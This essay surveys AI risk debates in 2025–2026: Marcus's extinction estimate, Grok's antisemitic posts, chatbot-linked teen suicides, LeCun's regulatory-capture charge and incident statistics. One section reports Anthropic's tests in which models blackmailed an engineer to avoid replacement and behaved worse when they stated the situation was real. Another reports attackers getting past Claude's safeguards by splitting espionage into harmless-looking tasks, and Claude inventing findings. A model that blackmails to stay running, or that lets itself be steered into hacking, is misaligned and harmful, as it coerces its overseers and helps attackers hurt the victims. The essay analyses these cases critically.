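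The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe AI differently in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They group language models with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as systematic ways of reorganizing relations among people. A model connects its user with the many people who wrote its training text, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. They consider it a category error to see large models as independent agents in the making. They think stories about all-powerful AI are "not nearly weird enough", because the real singularity began with the Industrial Revolution two centuries ago and has been far messier than anyone foresaw.

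They share Narayanan and Kapoor's interest in history and institutions, but they focus less on how fast AI spreads than on how it changes other social arrangements. Their approach would have researchers study changes in how offices, courts or newspapers work, which incident databases seldom record. It is less useful for dealing with an AI agent that breaks into a computer. The break-in is no less dangerous if the agent has no motives, and markets and bureaucracies have often produced disasters that none of the people in them wanted.

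## Grok, chatbot deaths and Marcus's higher estimate, 2025

In July 2025 Marcus wrote in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* that he now put the chance of human extinction from AI at "maybe 3%". He raised his estimate because of the conduct of Elon Musk's company xAI, not because he had come to think more highly of the technology. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced antisemitic and violent text for days, and Musk had talked calmly about the possibility that AI would turn out badly for humanity. Marcus already distrusted AI companies more than the other skeptics did.

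### From "vanishingly unlikely" to 3 percent

Marcus had set out his earlier view in a 2023 essay, *p(doom)*. He took p(doom) to mean the chance that humans die out soon, say within a hundred years. He defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills 1 percent or more of the population, and thought one was far more likely than extinction, which requires killing people everywhere on earth. Covid had killed about one person in 1,000, and he doubted that even a nuclear war would kill everyone. He admitted that his failure to imagine how machines could kill everyone proved little, since people had also failed to imagine aircraft and nuclear weapons.

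He still held this view in May 2025, when he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. In *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira (2025) described the dispute as whether p(doom) was about 50 percent or less than 1 percent. Marcus later recalled that at the time he had thought catastrophe likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely". He gave no number for that phrase, so it is unclear exactly how far his estimate rose. It would have tripled from 1 percent or risen thirtyfold from 0.1 percent.

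Marcus's higher estimate was still low for the industry. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), and Musk had gone as high as 20 percent. Amodei's wording also covers outcomes short of extinction, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A closer comparison is the median AI expert's estimate in the forecasting tournament of late 2022, which was also 3 percent for extinction by 2100. LeCun gives no number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that he considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

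### Grok and its owner

On Tuesday, July 8, Grok attacked Jews on the social network X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that xAI deleted most of the more offensive posts and promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The next day Musk presented a new version, Grok 4. He said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also repeated his plan to put Grok into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and spoke of building a "legion" of 5,000. Marcus thought Musk eventually wanted tens of billions of robots.

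Marcus gathered from xAI's explanation that three small changes had produced huge, unexpected effects, and he inferred that the company aligned its models mainly by trial and error. As he understood it, Musk planned to fix the next model by training it only on material Musk approved of. That worried Marcus too, because Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering a question, even one about pizza. He agreed with an Anthropic employee that developers should know about such behavior before they release a model, and concluded that xAI had either skipped the usual checks or done them badly.

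Marcus then listed 11 conditions under which somebody might "really screw up the planet". They included a powerful person with worldwide reach, devoted followers, leverage over governments, a physical presence in much of the world, and powerful AI that nobody fully controls. The person would also have to wish humanity harm or be recklessly indifferent to it. He thought Musk fitted the description and saw almost no regulation that would restrain him. As Marcus was writing, the *Washington Post* reported that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok.

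The charge that Musk is indifferent depends heavily on one remark. Hetzner also quoted him as finding the speed of AI progress "a little terrifying", which sounds more like resignation. The difference matters little for the risk, because an executive who builds the system exposes other people to the same danger whether or not he is frightened.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory explains Grok's outburst fairly well, since a cheap consumer product failed in public and its maker hurried to repair it. It explains the Defense Department's decision less well. They expect faulty systems to fail at small jobs first, and Grok did, but the department took it on within about a week anyway. How much this counts against their theory depends on what the department used Grok for, because drafting memos requires much less trust than choosing targets.

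### Can a reckless owner raise the risk of extinction?

Marcus called Grok a long way from AGI, and his list requires AI that is massively empowered but "not necessarily very smart". This part of his reasoning is sound, because a faulty system does more damage the more it controls and the less anyone checks it, whatever its intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, but they expect companies and regulators to limit a system's power, whereas Marcus thought Musk would not.

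Marcus's step from there to extinction is weaker. If there is a 50 percent chance that a reckless person gives AI enormous reach, and a 20 percent chance that it then goes badly wrong worldwide, a total risk of 3 percent still requires a 30 percent chance that the disaster leaves no survivors. These numbers are illustrative, but his reasons for expecting survivors had not changed. He repeated in July that people are resourceful and genetically and geographically diverse. The robots are the most plausible item on his list for reaching people scattered over the whole earth, but he put the chance of Musk deploying a billion of them this decade near zero, and the chance for the next decade not much higher.

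He ended by warning that a powerful person might launch an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", a phrase Altman had used in the Senate in 2023. Such harm can fall far short of extinction. The events of July are reasonable evidence for a higher chance of catastrophe, as Marcus defined it in 2023, but in May he already thought catastrophe was likely.

It is also unclear how much Marcus learned that week. Learning that a precondition for a danger exists is a good reason to raise an estimate. If all the risk came from someone like Musk running a leading AI company, and Marcus had thought there was a one-in-three chance of that, learning it was true would triple the risk. For the risk to rise thirtyfold, he would have to have thought the chance was one in 30. But Musk already owned X and ran xAI in May. Marcus had also considered the general danger two years earlier in *p(doom)*, where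 he quoted the education-technology researcher Nirmal Patel on what "one crazy leader" could do with atomic bombs. The new evidence was Musk's remark, Grok's behavior, xAI's response and the Defense Department's interest. This evidence justifies some increase, but a dramatic one suggests either that his estimate in May left out something he knew or that he overreacted in July.

His forecasting record could not show which. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated in 2024 that it would take on the order of a million forecasts to distinguish a forecaster who never goes below 3 percent from a perfect one. Marcus addressed this kind of objection in *p(doom)*, writing that being unable to estimate a danger does not protect anyone from it. He also quoted Aryeh Englander, a graduate student working on such estimates, who thought a p(doom) matters only through the decisions it affects. By that standard the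 change in Marcus's estimate was small, because he responded to Grok by calling for legal liability, audits, malpractice standards and international treaties, and he had wanted liability and outside scrutiny for years.

### Marcus's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Two months later Marcus wrote a review for the *Times Literary Supplement* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so governments should halt the development of such systems. Marcus introduced his review to subscribers in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* with the words "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted and answered the review's main passages in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

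Marcus conceded that AI might go rogue, that nobody yet knows how to make machines behave in ways compatible with human interests, and that finding out will be very hard. He thought superintelligence might come relatively soon, and he accepted that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. LeCun accepts much less, and Marcus wrote more scornfully about extinction in 2026.

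Marcus summarized the book's argument in three premises: superintelligence will inevitably come, it will inevitably try to eliminate all humans, and people can stop it only by not building it. He disputed the last two. On motives, he pointed out that existing AI systems had shown no malice. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the book does not predict malice. An AI that pursued some goal with enough skill might destroy people because they were in its way, as people destroy many things they don't hate. This reply is hard to dismiss given Marcus's July argument that a human owner's reckless indifference could be enough for disaster.

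Marcus thought a superintelligence might defeat humanity but could also fail, because plans go wrong and people would fight back. He accused Yudkowsky and Soares of stringing improbable events together. A plan with five steps that each have an even chance of success works only about 3 percent of the time. Mowshowitz answered that the AI in the book tries several routes and keeps others in reserve. Ten independent plans with a 3 percent chance each would give it a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But the plans would probably not be independent, because a failed attack would warn people and help them defend themselves against the next. The disagreement is therefore partly about how soon people would notice an attack and how quickly they could act.

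Marcus argued in 2023 and July 2025 that people are too widely dispersed to die out, but this also depends on the type of threat. In his examples, Covid and nuclear war, nobody hunts down the survivors. The hostile superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe might do so, or might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else. Dispersal is therefore a poor defense against it, though a good one against the criminals and accidents that Marcus fears most.

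Mowshowitz added that a large chance of losing would be reason enough not to build such a system. Marcus's 3 percent is smaller than the chance Mowshowitz had in mind, but it isn't negligible, because a 3 percent chance that everyone dies has the same expected death toll as three disasters that each just meet his definition of a catastrophe.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Marcus raised his estimate in response to Grok's posts, which are not known to have caused any deaths. His July post did not mention Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old whose suicide in 2024 had already led to a lawsuit.

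Fortune (2026) reported that Setzer had sexualized conversations with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), she alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an abusive relationship. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

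The case never reached a jury because Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026 described in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings, and the parties did not disclose the terms. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the two sides 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No court therefore decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. Because he had already been struggling with his mental health, the cause remains uncertain, as in the Belgian case of 2023.

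Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November court filing, arguing that he had bypassed its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

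Raine's death, unlike the Belgian one, directly tests Altman's assurance to the Senate that OpenAI's models would not encourage self-harm. The parents' and the company's accounts can both be true if ChatGPT gave the right response many times and the wrong one at other times. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Lawsuits against the company have multiplied since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in a coordinated action in October 2026. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

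### Do the deaths show that present harms matter most?

Marcus had the strongest claim to have foreseen such cases, since in 2022 he had predicted a chatbot-related death. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a related harm, "AI psychosis", in the guide they published within weeks of the Raine suit. They had always expected accidents in consumer products, so the deaths fit their theory. LeCun's argument that defenders with AI would hold off attackers applies no better to these deaths than to the Belgian one.

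If the families' accounts are right, these cases are strong evidence that AI can already contribute to severe harm. They do not show that present harms matter more than extinction, because that also depends on how likely extinction is, and a chatbot's conversations with a distressed teenager provide little evidence about that. The distraction claim also needs evidence that fear of extinction drew effort away from cases like these. Families, lawyers and state attorneys general pursued them in the same years that executives were warning about extinction. Legislators might have acted sooner if they had heard fewer such warnings, but these lawsuits can't show that.

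The deaths also make it harder to treat present harms and alignment as competing concerns. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to direct people in crisis towards help but could not make it do so reliably over a long conversation. This is a small example of the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, although a superintelligence that evaded its makers would pose many difficulties that a chatbot does not. Marcus's refusal in March 2023 to choose between present harms and alignment fits this evidence better than his later claim about distraction.

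How institutions responded matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats that November. Their theory predicts such repairs, but these came after the deaths and after the families had sued. Garcia's suit settled in about 15 months, far less than the decade Marcus had told Senator Hawley a lawsuit can take. But a private settlement sets no precedent, so other families still have to prove their own cases. The 2026 suits don't yet show that the repairs failed, since they may concern conversations from before the changes.

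### Blackmail in the laboratory

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers that June, and many also resorted to blackmail.

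Such a test isn't an AI incident, because no real person was harmed or nearly harmed. The researchers had closed off most of the model's other options, so the share of runs that ended in blackmail is a poor guide to how often a model would try it in ordinary work. Anthropic knew of no such case in actual use. But researchers can repeat a test and change one detail at a time, which they can't do with Raine's conversations. In one version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This is a reason to doubt that good behavior in an obvious test would carry over to real use.

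Narayanan and Kapoor published their main essay a month before the first report. They treat deception by models as an engineering problem. On their view, a blackmail test is useful because it lets developers correct the fault before anyone gets hurt. They later accepted that tests often miss misalignment, so they would still want outside limits on a model's access.

In the review quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Marcus included AI blackmail among the improbable steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario. The tests make an attempt at blackmail look much less improbable. They also weaken his point about malice, since a model can threaten an engineer without hating them. They do not affect his doubt that everyone would give in to the blackmail without the authorities noticing.

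LeCun later explained the 2026 break-ins by saying that the agents had done what people asked them to do. That explanation would fit these tests poorly, because nobody had asked the models to blackmail anyone. He could reasonably object that the researchers had built a situation in which blackmail was the obvious move, but an employer could accidentally create a similar situation by giving an AI assistant access to the company's email.

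## The AI-run espionage report of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and that Claude had done most of the work. Unlike the company's blackmail tests, this case had real victims. LeCun dismissed the report as part of a campaign for regulation that would protect Anthropic from competitors. Security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its account.

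### What Anthropic reported

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September. It spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organizations. The attackers had targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the announcement published with the report on November 13, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

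The attackers chose the targets themselves. They told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take.

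Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

If "a handful" means about five, the campaign failed against five targets in six. An AI travel agent with that record would soon lose its customers, but a spy can ignore the failures and still benefit from the successes. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, at least when the user is an attacker. However, errors and repeated attempts make attackers easier to notice, and Anthropic wrote that the sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems.

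### LeCun's two claims

After the report came out, Democratic senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. LeCun replied on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He added that these people were using "dubious studies" to scare everyone so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reported. He was still Meta's chief AI scientist but was reportedly preparing to leave, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

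LeCun made one claim about Anthropic's motive and another about its evidence. Neither proves the other, because a company's motive doesn't determine whether its report is accurate. But Anthropic held nearly all the records, so outsiders could check little of the report and had to decide how far to trust the company, and a financial interest is relevant to that decision.

The report only partly fits LeCun's account of Anthropic's motive. Anthropic urged security teams to use AI for defense and asked the industry to share threat information and strengthen its safeguards. It did not propose restrictions on open-weight models, and the attackers had used a closed one. A legal duty to maintain safeguards would still be hardest on open-weight developers, because users can remove the safeguards. Anthropic also had a more direct commercial interest, since it told readers that the abilities the attackers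 exploited made Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

The Stack reported that a security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers needed an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Claude may have been better at the work than any model they could run privately. But using it meant that its developer could watch their accounts and close them. Jeffrey Ding had pointed out this advantage of closed models when he testified beside LeCun in 2023. LeCun did not address it in his reply to Murphy.

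### What outsiders could check

Anthropic did not publish any "indicators of compromise", such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Companies that report a hacking campaign usually publish these so that other organizations can look for them on their own networks. Kostas T, a consultant quoted by The Stack, rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist, who uses the name djnn, objected that readers could verify very little of it and could not tell who was at risk or how to recognize an AI agent on a network.

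Other companies had provided more detail. In October the security firm Volexity reported that a group it believed to be linked to China was using language models, and it included technical indicators. Volexity acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this and explained what had persuaded it, including the group's pace and some nonsensical decisions. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to *Anthropicが中国の国家支援ハッカーがClaude Codeで自律的なサイバー攻撃を行ったと発表し技術的な証拠を示さず批判された*, from 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese log of disputes involving technology companies. IBTimes UK wrote that Anthropic stood by its findings and said it had not yet published some of its evidence. A company may have good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting victims, but outsiders still can't test its claims.

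The attribution to China had the least public evidence behind it. LeCun reposted a message from Arnaud Bertrand, who had asked Claude whether Anthropic's report contained any evidence that a Chinese state group was responsible, and Claude had replied that it contained none. The report is 13 pages long, so this answer is easy to check, and it is correct. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and described its methods but did not explain how it had identified the group's sponsor. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, but governments accused of spying usually deny it whether or not they are guilty.

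Anthropic also made an error that encouraged doubt. It first announced that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", so the first figure was at least hundreds of times too high. The full report had given the lower rate.

### How much did Claude do by itself?

Anthropic based its figure of 80 to 90 percent on the operation's pace, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it did not show the calculation. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Measured by time, people did between 1 and 14 percent of the work, which makes the operation look almost autonomous. It looks firmly under human direction if one counts important decisions instead, because people selected the targets and approved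 each major escalation.

Anthropic treated the speed of the requests as proof that Claude was acting autonomously. The speed does suggest that software, rather than a person typing, was giving Claude its tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of how many judgments Claude made, since ordinary scripts are fast too. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, made a similar point in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She found the 90 percent figure hard to believe and thought existing tools could achieve similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also suspected exaggeration, but he found several details credible, including the small number of successes and the need to correct Claude's mistakes. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, considered the attacks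 trivial but worried about how much of the coordination Claude had handled.

None of these experts had seen the records either, so their doubts are mostly about plausibility. The AI Incident Database lists the case as one incident with 34 reports, including Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). The reports are not independent confirmations, because nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic.

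### Evidence from elsewhere

Other evidence from 2025 had already made the general claim believable. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's report, reported that the AI company XBOW had topped a US leaderboard for finding security flaws after submitting more than 1,000 in a few months. In an August contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing. These results came from people trying to improve security, and finding a flaw is only one part of a break-in. But in July, Ukrainian officials found Russian malware that used a language model to automate an attack.

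The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, took Anthropic's account seriously in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*. It said the campaign appeared to be the first publicly known case of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets outside a test. It also noted that the extent of the damage was unknown, and that such attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, including default passwords and software that hasn't been updated. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, thought AI gave a real advantage in speed and scale to attackers who don't much mind being noticed, and expected Western agencies to keep working slowly and quietly.

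Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further cyber operations among the misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, emphasized that individuals could now do what had previously required a government. This matters for marginal risk because a state that already employs skilled hackers mostly saves labor by using AI, while a lone criminal may gain a new ability. Anthropic warned that it had chosen its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are, and they also come from the company whose claims were in question.

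Evidence from another company came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. After that, it was hard to maintain that AI agents could not break into a real company. The Hugging Face case can't show that the attackers of September 2025 were Chinese, or that Claude did 80 percent of their work. LeCun's word "dubious" therefore fits those two claims much better than the central finding that an AI agent had done a large part of a real intrusion.

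### The regulatory-capture charge since 2023

LeCun had been making the claim about motive for two years. On October 29, 2023, he wrote in an X post, which DailyAI quoted, that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was replying to a fellow academic, whom he accused, along with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, of "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. Bengio had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. LeCun warned that if the campaign succeeded, a few companies would control AI, the danger he had described to the Senate that September.

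He thus distinguished between executives who were lobbying and academics whose fears helped those executives. He was not consistent about the executives. In an interview that month, covered in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex", the belief that only the leading companies could develop AI safely. A company with that belief could be sincere in its warnings.

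Meta, LeCun's employer, had its own interests in the debate. Fortune (2023) reported that by December 2023 Meta and IBM were campaigning against Google and Microsoft for rules that favored open models. But some opponents of open release did not sell closed models. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, which had long criticized Meta over social media, told Fortune that releasing open models without guardrails was "completely irresponsible".

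On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The espionage report came out a month later, so his accusation can't have depended on it. Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) summarized it as a claim that Anthropic was using fear to win strict rules that only it could easily follow.

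### Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Scott Alexander tried to refute all such theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argued first that experts outside the companies were just as worried as those inside. He cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. He also named people who had left AI companies to warn about the technology. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

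The survey counts against LeCun's 2023 claim that very few of his academic colleagues believed in the "doomsday scenarios". The claim appears in the longer text of his post, preserved in a forum thread, *Regulate Us!*. Researchers who put the risk at 10 percent evidently don't regard doom as a fantasy spread by three executives, though LeCun could say that they don't really believe in it, since they still expect to survive.

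Alexander's second argument was that Amodei could not have invented his fears about AI to protect Anthropic, because he had voiced them before he founded it. Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

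His third argument was that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and a complaint from within the industry supports him. Fortune quoted a critic who blamed Amodei for the public's hostility to AI, which had contributed to opposition to new data centers. Anthropic needs data centers as much as its competitors do, so frightening the public is a poor way to gain an advantage over them.

These arguments defeat the claim that AI companies made up the danger to help their business, but they are less effective against a milder version of LeCun's charge. People who sincerely fear AI still choose which findings to publish, how to headline them and which rules to support, and their company's interests can influence these choices without their noticing. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepted that the insiders believed their warnings but said this was no reason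 for anyone else to believe them.

Alexander's evidence about motives also can't show what regulation would do. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that fear of superintelligence was leading to decisions that made AI less transparent and concentrated it in fewer hands. This could happen even if everyone involved were honest, and the cooperation among leading developers that Amodei wanted in 2017 might have the same result. One can accept this danger and still want regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Noah thought Donald Trump was foolish to say that no rules were needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Marcus took much the same position before the Senate in 2023.

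The skeptics' motives are open to suspicion too. Alexander pointed out that LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, traced much of that year's criticism of AI safety advocates to industry insiders and political groups with reasons to keep AI unregulated. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a view, it would discredit both sides. None of this shows whether the espionage report was accurate, since Hinton and the surveyed academics had no more access to Anthropic's records than LeCun did.

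### Marcus's forecast of a cyberattack

Marcus had predicted something like this campaign, though with low confidence. At the start of 2025, he wrote in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that "we may well see a large-scale cyberattack" in which generative AI played an important causal role. In an essay for *Politico*, one of a series on improbable but world-changing events, he went further and warned of the worst cyberattack in history, which he described to his subscribers as a "small but very real possibility". heise online noted that he gave this warning although he considered generative AI fundamentally limited. The two views are compatible, because a criminal can do a great deal of damage with an unreliable tool.

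The campaign fits the first prediction if "large-scale" refers to the number of targets, but not if it refers to damage, since there were only a handful of known intrusions and no public estimate of the harm. Anthropic called the campaign a large-scale cyberattack. It was nowhere near the worst attack in history. Because "may well" isn't a probability, even a clear success would have been hard to score. *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, showed a 19 percent chance for the milder prediction, but only three people had contributed forecasts.

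Marcus did not claim the campaign as a successful prediction in his review that December. His count of 16 correct out of 17 high-confidence predictions left out the cyberattack, and he wrote that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable". The passwords Claude invented support him on reliability, but the successful intrusions show that an agent too unreliable for most businesses can still be useful to a spy.

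Narayanan and Kapoor seem not to have commented on the case at the time, though they returned to cyber risk in 2026. Their April essay had warned of the method the attackers used to get past Claude's training, which was to split a crime into harmless-looking steps. The essay had recommended defenses outside the model, and the one that worked here was Anthropic's monitoring of accounts, though only after some intrusions had succeeded. Narayanan had told Ajeya Cotra that he would change his mind if attackers gained an advantage over defenders as AI improved. A campaign that failed against most of its targets is weak evidence of such an advantage, though IAPS warned that poorly resourced targets such as hospitals and schools might struggle to keep up.

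## The record at the end of 2025, scored against the forecasts

The AI Incident Database lists about 740 incidents for 2023 to 2025, and the number rose steeply each year. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, gives totals of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The previous edition put the 2024 total 56.4 percent above 2023's, according to RockCyber's *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends*, so the figure for 2023 was about 149. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. None of these totals is final, because the database's editors keep adding older incidents.

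The OECD's automatic monitor, which covers news in several languages, records far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. It averaged 326 a month in the six months to January 2026, nearly as many as the database lists for all of 2025. Stanford HAI found a sharp increase in both sources but relied mainly on the database, whose records it considered more stable.

### What kinds of harm?

The most detailed breakdown comes from the AI Incident Tracker, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives totals from a copy of the tracker's data dated June 10, 2026. The copy includes incidents from before 2023 and after 2025, so the totals only approximate the record for 2023 to 2025.

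| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| System failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |

Misuse has grown fastest. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that incidents involving malicious actors had increased eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, deepfake video has caused more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and software that generates images, voices or video now accounts for around half of all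 reports. The share attributed in the tracker to a system's lack of ability or robustness fell over the same period, though the number of such incidents may still have risen.

The recorded misuse, mostly familiar crimes committed with new tools, is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies. The breakdown fits Marcus's expectations less well. In his 2023 post on the Belgian suicide, he wrote that misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs would probably do society more damage than bad medical and psychiatric advice from chatbots. Crime did come to dominate the database. But Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports about people's interactions with chatbots, including "AI psychosis", increased. Lost jobs hardly appear in the database, because systemic harm is difficult to record.

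Severity is harder to establish than type. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a harm scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The number of incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. The total number of incidents rose by 56 percent, so the more serious ones seem to have increased faster than the rest.

These scores are rough. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from what a person would give. On a five-point scale, an error that large can cause a moderate harm to be rated as catastrophic. The tracker also rates each kind of harm in three ways, as direct, indirect or inferred, and Giudici and colleagues explain that the inferred rating is based on what an incident's description implies.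 A high score therefore doesn't always mean that someone documented severe harm.

The tracker also places 35 percent of incidents in the European Union's "high risk" class and 3 percent in the class that EU law prohibits, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. These shares don't measure how serious the incidents were, because EU law assigns the classes mainly by what a system is for. A hiring tool can be high risk even if its mistake was small, and a chatbot that contributes to a death may belong to a lower class.

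"Mostly mundane" fairly describes how people and AI systems caused harm between 2023 and 2025, since most of the methods were old ones, such as impersonation, fraud and bad advice. But the phrase understates the harm to some victims, who lost their savings or their lives, or found sexual images of themselves online. On the OECD's scale the deaths are serious incidents, but no well-known event of those years seems to qualify as an AI disaster, and none came close to Marcus's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of 1 percent of humanity.

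It is less clear whether the increase came from wider use or better AI. Globaia concludes that documented harm follows deployment rather than capability, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on deployment. Booth points out that deepfake incidents multiplied as deepfakes became more convincing and easier to make. Both explanations probably apply, because better quality is one reason more people use a tool.

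### Why the counts can't measure danger

Nobody can read a rate of harm from these totals. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

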